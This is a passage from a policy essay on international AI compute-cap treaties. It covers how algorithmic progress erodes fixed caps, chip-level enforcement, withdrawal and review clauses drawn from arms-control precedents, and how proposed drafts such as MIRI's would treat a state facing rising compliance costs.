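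A compute cap could include a similar clause in case a state outside the agreement trains a larger model. Like OpenAI's clause about careless rivals, Article 21 let the party that wanted relief judge whether it was justified, but it at least required that party to specify its increase and let the others make proportionate ones. The second treaty added consultation. AI signatories would have less time to consult, because a training run may take months rather than the years needed to build a battleship, and a government might learn of the run only once the model was in use. Raising the cap would also increase the danger if the main risk were losing control of a model rather than falling behind a rival.

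### Why a fixed compute cap loosens by itself

A compute cap limits the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. As algorithms improve, developers can train an equally capable model with fewer operations, so a fixed cap permits more capable models every year. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that a threshold must fall over time to keep covering the same dangerous capabilities. The paper compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which specify a hard cap, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The 10²⁴ cap is in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that also provides for fast changes to its thresholds.

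Suppose the cap is 10²⁴ operations and algorithms become *g* times as efficient each year. After *t* years, a run at the cap achieves what would have taken 10²⁴ × *g*ᵗ operations at the start. To keep the effective limit constant, the parties have to lower the cap to 10²⁴ / *g*ᵗ.

If *g* is 3, a run at the fixed cap can achieve after three years what would have taken 27 times as many operations at the start. Keeping the effective limit constant then means lowering the cap to about 3.7 × 10²² operations. The last column of the table shows how many H100s, a common type of AI chip, could complete a run at the lowered cap in 30 days, assuming each does roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second.

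| Yearly gain in efficiency | Effective loosening of a fixed cap after three years | Cap that holds the effective limit constant | Chips needed for a 30-day run at that cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 5.8 times | 1.7 × 10²³ | 165 |
| 3 times | 27 times | 3.7 × 10²² | 36 |
| 5.3 times | 149 times | 6.7 × 10²¹ | 7 |
| 6 times | 216 times | 4.6 × 10²¹ | 5 |

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024), an influential study, found that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, which is a gain of 2.8 times a year. Its 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months gives the gains of 5.3 and 1.8 times a year. For running models rather than training them, Gundlach and colleagues estimated a gain of roughly 3 times a year from benchmark prices.

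Algorithmic progress may not have a single rate. In another paper, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the measured gain came from changes that help large models more than small ones, so small models had improved far more slowly. If a cap fell from 10²⁴ to 10²², it would move into the range where progress may be slower, and a formula based on the largest models could then tighten the limit more than the parties intended.

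### The trouble with a formula

An error in the yearly rate compounds. If the treaty sets a factor of 3 and the true rate is 6, the effective limit becomes eight times as loose in three years. If the true rate is 1.8, it becomes more than four times as strict. Each state would have reason to argue for the rate that suits it. A state with plenty of chips and a safety programme it distrusts might want a low estimate so that the cap falls slowly, while a state that feared its rivals' models would want a high one.

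The best evidence of how much a developer's algorithms have improved is also private to that developer. Under a formula based on measured progress, disclosing an improvement would lower the developer's own cap, so developers would have a reason to hide their discoveries, even those that would help others with safety. An inspector could measure the improvement by rerunning old and new training methods side by side, but the developer would have to reveal its most valuable secrets.

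Parties can avoid measurement by fixing a schedule, such as dividing the cap by 3 every January. Everyone can check the date and plan for the next cut, but the schedule may turn out to be badly wrong. As a middle course modeled on the Montreal procedure, the treaty could set a default schedule and let an expert panel recommend a different cut each year, which the parties could adopt by a qualified majority. The treaty could also restrict how far a vote may move the cap in one year, to limit both errors and lobbying. The parties would still dispute the rate, but they would have a date for settling it and a default cut if they failed to agree.

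A cap becomes harder to enforce as it falls. Koopmanschap and Barten find that inspectors can mostly detect data centres with about 10,000 H100-equivalent chips if nobody tries to hide them. At 1,000 chips the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. Under the assumption used in the table, a run of 10²⁴ operations needs about 1,000 chips for a month, so a run at the original cap already fits in a data centre too small for satellites to detect reliably. A run of 3.7 × 10²² operations would need only 36 chips.

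A low cap can still be enforceable. If the parties track every new chip from the factory to a monitored facility, they have to search only for chips hidden before the agreement began. But Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that on the order of a million chips might be unaccounted for. They also expect enforcement to become more expensive as the cap falls, because more actors can then breach it. Their analysis covers only technical feasibility, and political resistance to inspections may be the bigger obstacle.

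Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, answer part of the worry about better algorithms. These usually help developers with the most computing power too, so the most capable models will probably still be the ones trained with the most compute. Their developers can use them to build defences against weaker models. An agreement may then need to govern only the most capable models at any given time, rather than hold capabilities at a fixed level for ever.

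This is a good argument for rules on how the largest models are trained and tested. It is less convincing for a hard cap, because a cap stops the developers with the most chips from using them to stay ahead. The argument also depends on defences keeping pace. If a certain level of capability is enough to cause a catastrophe and no defence exists, someone else having a better model does not make the world much safer.

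### Rules built into the chips

Aarne and Petrie propose enforcing rules, and any later changes to them, on AI chips themselves. Under flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, each chip would sit in a tamper-resistant enclosure with a second processor that could prove to outsiders what the chip had been used for, or block prohibited uses. The rules would be software, so the parties could update them without replacing the chips. Aarne and Petrie expect that early versions may not be secure enough for rival states to trust.

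In the basic design, a small group of major states must all sign each new set of rules. Each set expires after a period such as three months, and a chip that has not received a valid update by then shuts down. This prevents a state from quietly continuing to use last year's looser rules. If the states cannot agree on new rules, a majority of them can extend the current ones, so a single state cannot shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign.

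Unanimity makes it hard for one bloc to write rules that cripple another's chips, but it also lets the state most willing to take risks block new restrictions. The Montreal rule would avoid this, but Aarne and Petrie doubt that major powers would accept being outvoted on something so important. They may be right, since the states in the ozone talks did not believe that their military positions depended on refrigerants.

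The power to extend old rules creates another weakness. All the states could sign a stricter update while a few of them secretly sign an extension of the old rules and load it onto chips in a hidden data centre. Those chips could not detect the newer rules. Requiring more signatures for an extension would make this harder, but it would also make it easier for a minority to block an extension until the others met its demands. Chips could instead report which version they are running, but this would not help with chips that a state claimed to have lost.

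The hardware could not control some thresholds. The parties would have to decide which chips need the extra processor and how large a cluster of ordinary chips a company may own. A state with its own factories could ignore a new threshold and make chips without the device. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect the parties to monitor and renegotiate these thresholds continuously, tightening them if small clusters prove more dangerous than expected and loosening them if oversight works well. Even a highly automated agreement would depend partly on bargaining, which brings risks of deadlock and false claims.

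They also consider a ratchet under which the rules could only become more permissive. States might join more readily if they knew that nobody could impose stricter rules later. But the parties would have to start with strict rules, before they had much evidence of danger, and could not tighten them if a risk turned out to be worse than they thought. A falling compute cap needs the opposite arrangement, in which the rules become stricter over time.

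### When the adjustment becomes the lasting cost

Under a fixed compute cap, algorithmic progress lets developers do more each year with the same compute. A cap that falls with algorithmic progress protects safety by removing this relief, which may have been what made the cap bearable for developers under the agreement. The burden of a cap already grows as chips get cheaper and outsiders catch up, and a falling cap makes it grow faster.

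In the earlier example, B's compliance was worth 10 per period to developer A, and A's discount factor was 0.7. With those values, A would stay in the agreement even at a permanent cost of about 7 per period.

Suppose the tightening rule raises A's cost from 4 by 1 each year. The cost reaches 7 after three years and 8 after four, when A would rather leave. B can work out the same date, so it has reason to stop complying before A does. A rule that keeps raising the cost of compliance indefinitely can therefore weaken the agreement well before that cost becomes intolerable.

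The limit of 7 is 70 percent of what B's compliance is worth to A, so it changes as that value changes. If more capable models make an unrestrained rival more dangerous and raise the value to 12, A will bear a cost of up to 8.4. A rule can safely tighten for longer if the parties' fear of one another's models grows as fast as the cost of restraint, or if they share the cost, as countries did through the ozone fund.

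Drafters could also set a floor that the cap could not fall below without another vote by the parties. This would let A plan for the cost, but once the cap reached the floor, better algorithms would start to loosen it again. With efficiency tripling every year, the effective limit would double in about seven and a half months.

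## Exit and review terms in proposed AI treaties

A state that can no longer bear the cost of a compute cap is bound by the terms it signed and, where those don't cover exit, by the general law of treaties. Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state leave as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. The rules for treaties without a withdrawal clause (Article 56) and for fundamental changes of circumstances (Article 62) offer little to a state whose only complaint is cost. Finke finds it hard to predict when Article 62 might apply, but considers one scenario likely: a state outside the agreement gains a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the signatories. However, writers on AI treaties already discuss that possibility, so signatories could hardly claim later that they had not foreseen it.

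The convention treats suspension much like withdrawal. Under Article 57, a state may suspend a treaty if the treaty allows it or if every party consents. A state that wants temporary relief from a cap will therefore usually need either an escape clause or the consent of every other party.

Arms control negotiators have mostly relied on withdrawal clauses, many of which use the same formula. A state may leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject "have jeopardized the supreme interests of its country". The state makes this judgment itself, so a government facing very high costs could invoke the formula, though the other parties might reject its reasons. It must usually give three to twelve months' notice.

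### What happened when states left

The United States used this formula to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which restricted defences against long-range missiles. President George W. Bush argued that the treaty kept the country from developing protection against missiles fired by terrorists or rogue states. That cost would have lasted as long as the treaty did, and a six-month suspension would have been too short to build a missile defence. The United States first asked Russia to amend the treaty or jointly set it aside. After Russia refused, the United States gave the required six months' notice in December 2001 and left in June 2002. The next day, Russia declared that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a nuclear arms agreement that had never entered into force.

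North Korea's departure from the NPT is still in dispute. The treaty requires a withdrawing state to give three months' notice and to state the extraordinary events behind its decision. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 but suspended it in June, one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it would leave the next day, arguing that only one day of the old notice remained. Many states never accepted this, and the United States considers North Korea to be in violation of the treaty. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions after North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006.

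New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed withdrawal but not suspension. Russia suspended its participation anyway in February 2023, accusing the United States of non-compliance. It refused inspections and withheld data, but said it would keep to the limits on weapons. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and began withholding its own data. The treaty expired in February 2026 with the suspension still in place. Because the treaty had no escape clause allowing temporary suspension, the two countries had not agreed on conditions, consequences or an end date for one.

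The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was much harder to leave. None of its five parties could end it before 31 December 1936, and a party had to give two years' notice, which then ended the treaty for everyone. Japan gave notice in December 1934, so the treaty ended on the earliest possible date, less than 15 years after it was signed. Until then, a party could call a conference if it thought changed circumstances had materially affected its naval security, but any amendment needed everyone's consent. The escape clause applied only in wartime, when a party could suspend most of its obligations if the war affected its naval defence. A party that found the limits too burdensome in year two could have called a conference, but it would have remained bound for more than 12 years if the others refused to change anything.

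### Finke's search for a condition that ends a cap

When one state withdraws, the cap remains for the others. Finke asks when the signatories together should raise it. He surveyed eight treaties or groups of treaties, including the four above, and none specifies a condition that would end the treaty because it had achieved its purpose. He therefore grades seven possible conditions against four criteria, which he ranks in this order:

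1. Accuracy: the condition reflects whether the risk has really fallen, even if companies or states try to manipulate it.
2. Preservation of sovereignty: signatories keep a plausible way out if their view of the risks changes.
3. Verifiability: everyone can tell when the condition has been met.
4. Precedent: earlier treaties have used something similar successfully.

| Condition for loosening the cap | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
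|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that the parties write later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

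The grades are Finke's qualitative judgments, and some are open to question. He gives the absence of incidents a high grade for verifiability, but notes that it can be unclear whether a system, its user or its maker caused the harm. A state that wanted to keep the cap could also provoke incidents. A global AI project is easy to verify, but if the cap could rise only after a particular state joined the project, that state could keep the cap in place by staying out.

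Preparedness, which covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, is the only condition with a high grade for accuracy, but nobody has worked out how to define it. The signatories might, for example, require a capable model that testers cannot get to produce harmful output. Finke describes one system that no single tester broke on all ten test cases in a total of 3,000 hours of testing. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people broke it on all ten within five days. A condition based on the first result would have loosened the cap too soon.

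Finke therefore recommends that the parties agree on the cap now and on the conditions for relaxing it later. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic social disruption. These conditions would need the parties' approval. If the parties had not agreed after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. He borrows this approach from the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, under which states promised to do research before they knew which measures to take. In Finke's version, the restrictions apply from the first day because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer was thinning.

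Any party could also withdraw because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke derives this period from his main scenario for a withdrawal, in which an outsider has enough chips to train at the cap, and he assumes that it is just starting to build a data centre for them. He also assumes that the cap is roughly what a single American data centre contributes to a frontier training run today. The fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale centre is 12 months, but one developer completed a frontier facility in around four months. A signatory that gave notice when construction began could therefore exceed the cap at about the time a builder that fast would finish.

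This leaves no time to notice the construction or decide how to respond. If noticing and deciding took three months, the signatory would be free in month seven, and an outsider that built at record speed would already have been training for three months. If the outsider took 12 months to build, the signatory would be free five months before it finished. Finke acknowledges that construction times could shorten and notes that four months is fairly brief by historical standards, at the 28th percentile among 86 agreements.

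Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider could build frontier AI. He cites disputed withdrawals from the ABM Treaty and the NPT, and the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty. The naval treaty is weak support for omitting the clause, because any party could end it for everyone after the first 14 years or so. Finke also bases his reasoning only on the threat from outsiders. A signatory whose costs had risen for some other reason could not lawfully withdraw before the end of the fifth year.

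### A draft that makes leaving unattractive

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's full draft of a treaty. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and restrict research into more efficient algorithms, which developers could otherwise use to make up for the cap. It has no end date, and Scher and colleagues think the halt might need to last for decades. They suggest that world leaders could lift the restrictions after researchers have built up a record of solving alignment problems over many years, but they leave the exact conditions open.

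The withdrawal clause uses the extraordinary events formula with 12 months' notice. During that time, the departing state must give up or permanently disable its chip-making equipment and every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. A cluster of that size cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the country would lose practically all its AI data centres. After it leaves, other states may still use "Protective Actions" against it if there is credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence. These include sabotage, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes.

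Scher and colleagues defend these terms by arguing that one state's departure to race for superintelligence could lead others to follow. Because sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme, they want to make a departing state unable, as well as unwilling, to build dangerous AI. They acknowledge that requiring a state to surrender equipment goes beyond any withdrawal clause they could readily find in earlier treaties. For states that want stronger barriers, they suggest that the United States and China could install switches in each other's data centres to permanently disable the chips.

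The draft schedules a review conference every three years, rather than every five as under the NPT, because AI changes quickly. Scher and colleagues think that even three years may be too long. All parties may attend, but only the Executive Council can amend the agreement, and it must do so by consensus. At first, the council's only members are the United States and China. Other states may recommend changes, which the council must consider but need not adopt. Scher and colleagues say that requiring consensus protects the agreement from short-term pressure to weaken it, and that changes are quicker when fewer states have to approve them.

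Technical limits can change faster than the main text. A technical body may alter the compute thresholds unless the United States or China vetoes the change. If delay would create a security risk, the body's head can change a threshold immediately, but the change expires after 30 days unless the council approves it. In practice the emergency power can only tighten a limit, since keeping a cap in place for another month seems unlikely to endanger security.

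An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It has the same cap, withdrawal terms and three-yearly reviews but spreads power more widely. A council of 15 members, ten of them elected by the parties, can change technical limits by majority vote. Amendments to the main text need every party's acceptance, but if the council recommends an amendment, silence for 90 days counts as acceptance. The newer version makes the main text easier to change if the United States and China agree, but gives every other state less influence over its own obligations.

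### Proposals that leave more room for development

Some proposals would let developers train more advanced models under supervision. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a "conditional" treaty, which would allow training above a compute threshold only under rigorous oversight. A state would pay for audits and face delays, but it would lose the full value of a large training run only if the overseers stopped it. It would therefore have less need of an escape clause. It could still face lasting costs, because every new model would need another round of audits.

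The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes Plan A, a proposed deal between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as arms control through joint regulation, so that neither country has to worry that the other is cutting corners. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the plan's principles include a ban on rapid, AI-driven acceleration of AI research and "total research transparency". AI would keep improving at something like its historical pace, so each country would give up less than under a hard cap. The target date would do little to help a country whose compliance costs rise in year two, because 2040 would still be about a decade away.

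Research transparency might make claims of hardship easier to judge, because each country could see what the other's developers were working on. But Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A relies on abilities that neither government has. China can direct firms and finance infrastructure, but is much less suited to independent auditing or truthful disclosure of work linked to its military. The United States has stronger legal institutions but is less able to direct companies quickly. If Friedman is right, both countries would have trouble with hardship claims as well as with proving compliance. The United States could document its companies' losses but might be unable to make them adapt. China would have trouble convincing Washington that its firms' losses were real, even though it could make those firms adapt.

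A Narrow Path, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, would begin with a 20-year ban on superintelligence, enforced through national licences and a treaty. The fixed period lets companies and governments plan, but a country in difficulty in year two would have 18 years left. Its reasons to stay could also weaken. A country that depends on imported chips has a lot to lose by breaking such a treaty, but much less once it has learned to make its own.

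### A compliant state in year two

To see how Finke's recommendation differs from the two versions of the MIRI draft, suppose the same medium-sized state signs each of them. It expects the cap to cost its economy $1 billion a month, but in month 18 the cost jumps to $5 billion, and its economists expect it to stay there. The state has complied fully and wants to continue, but not at this price. The figures are invented, and the totals below count only the state's losses from month 18 onwards.

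Under a treaty with no withdrawal clause, the state can ask the other parties for permission to suspend its obligations or leave. If one of them refuses, the state has to bear the cost. An appeal to changed circumstances would probably fail, because a fivefold rise in cost doesn't change what the cap requires.

Under Finke's recommendation, the state can leave quickly. If it gives notice in month 18, its obligations end in month 22, after it has lost $20 billion. It keeps its chips and may train whatever it likes. In his scenario, the main penalty is damage to its reputation, although the other signatories might leave too and start competing with it. If the state stays, its first scheduled chance of relief comes in month 60, after it has lost $210 billion.

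In month 60, the parties would discuss conditions related to safety, so the state's costs would not count as a reason to raise the cap. But if every party had to agree to an extension, the state would have a strong bargaining position, because it could threaten to let the agreement end for everyone unless it got better terms. Finke suggests that the parties could require the consent of only some signatories, which would remove this threat if the state were not among them. If the parties extended the agreement, the state would wait until month 84 and lose a total of $330 billion.

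Under the MIRI draft, the state could apply for a carve-out in month 18. The technical body may exempt activities that its head considers safe, such as safety evaluations, medical technology and self-driving vehicles, and may also allow training runs above the cap. If the state's losses came mostly from medical AI, a carve-out could solve its problem. But carve-outs depend on the safety of the activity, so a state will not get one for a large general-purpose model, however much it is losing. The draft sets no deadline for a decision. Either the United States or China can block a carve-out, and both might have companies that compete with the state's own.

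The state could instead wait for the review conference in month 36, by which time it would have lost $90 billion. It can speak there, but only the two council members can amend the agreement. If it gives notice in month 18, it leaves in month 30, having lost $60 billion and its large chip clusters. It still cannot train above the cap, and it loses the AI services it could run as a member, so a state that wanted only to save money would never withdraw.

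| Draft | Temporary relief | First scheduled chance to change the terms | Earliest exit | Position after leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No withdrawal clause | Only if every party consents | None | Only if every party consents | Depends on the terms of consent |
| Finke | None | Month 60, after losing $210 billion | Month 22, after losing $20 billion | Free to train, with a damaged reputation |
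| Scher and colleagues | A carve-out for a safe activity, if neither the US nor China objects | Month 36, after losing $90 billion | Month 30, after losing $60 billion | No large chip clusters, and still subject to Protective Actions |
| The earlier version | A carve-out for a safe activity, with two thirds of the council | Month 36, after losing $90 billion | Month 30, after losing $60 billion | The same |

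None of these drafts contains an escape clause for high costs. The carve-outs come closest, but they don't specify what a state must give up to use them or when the full obligation resumes. A state might prefer the earlier version to the newer one, because under the earlier version it could win ten votes on a 15-member council without the support of either superpower.

The first reviews may also come too late for the agreement itself. In the main example of Gan's model of a pause, monitoring becomes too expensive after month 18.9, long before a first review at month 36 or 60. The Washington Naval Treaty let a party call a conference as soon as its circumstances changed, but none of the three drafts does.

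The test gives a different result if the state is the United States or China. Under the newer MIRI draft, either could block any tightening of the cap as a council member, but would need the other's agreement to loosen it. If either withdrew, foreign officials would have to supervise the removal of its data centres, and other states would have to threaten a nuclear power with sabotage or air strikes. Those threats might be believable against a smaller state, but for the United States and China, the two states whose participation matters most, the withdrawal terms would probably work only as long as both wanted them to.

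### Whether a ban on catastrophic risk should allow relief

Many supporters of a compute cap would reply that the lack of relief is deliberate, because a training run that could produce an uncontrollable AI is just as dangerous when the state responsible is losing money. Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed a worldwide ban on training above a set threshold. A related policy paper had suggested an exemption for an international research consortium. *International treaty for global compute caps*, a discussion of the draft, calls such an exemption a very bad idea, because nobody knows how to build artificial general intelligence safely, so it does not matter who builds it. The same argument applies to an exemption for a state in hardship.

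Another reason to refuse relief is that a government asking to exceed the cap may have stopped believing in the danger. If it still believed in a serious risk of human extinction, it would probably accept a loss of $5 billion a month to avoid it. A government that no longer believes in the danger is a poor candidate for permission to take a larger risk.

The case for relief depends on what the state would do if the others refused. Suppose one exempted training run carries a 1 percent risk of catastrophe. If the parties refuse the exemption, there is a 20 percent chance that the state leaves and the agreement collapses, which would add 10 percentage points to the risk. Refusing therefore adds 2 points on average, twice as much as granting the exemption. But if four other states claim the same relief and each carries out one run, the five runs together carry a risk of about 4.9 percent, and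 refusing becomes safer. The withdrawal terms in the MIRI draft also make refusing safer by reducing the chance that a state leaves.

Nobody knows these probabilities, and an error in estimating the risk of a single run would matter far more than an error in the state's accounts. This favours refusing relief from the cap itself, at least while nobody can predict what a larger model will be able to do. It is a much weaker argument against relief from the agreement's other burdens. The parties could speed up approvals for smaller training runs or pay part of the cost of inspections without allowing anyone to train a more dangerous model. Scher and colleagues already allow less intrusive inspections for sensitive facilities, though to protect secrets rather than to save money.

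The parties could also compensate the state and leave the cap as it is, much as the ozone fund paid countries to stop using CFCs. This would deal with a lasting cost without adding to the danger. However, the state would have an incentive to exaggerate its losses, and lost business is harder to audit than a refitted factory. In the example, full compensation for the unexpected part of the loss would be $48 billion a year. The richest signatories would have to provide most of the money, and their own companies would also be losing business because of the cap.
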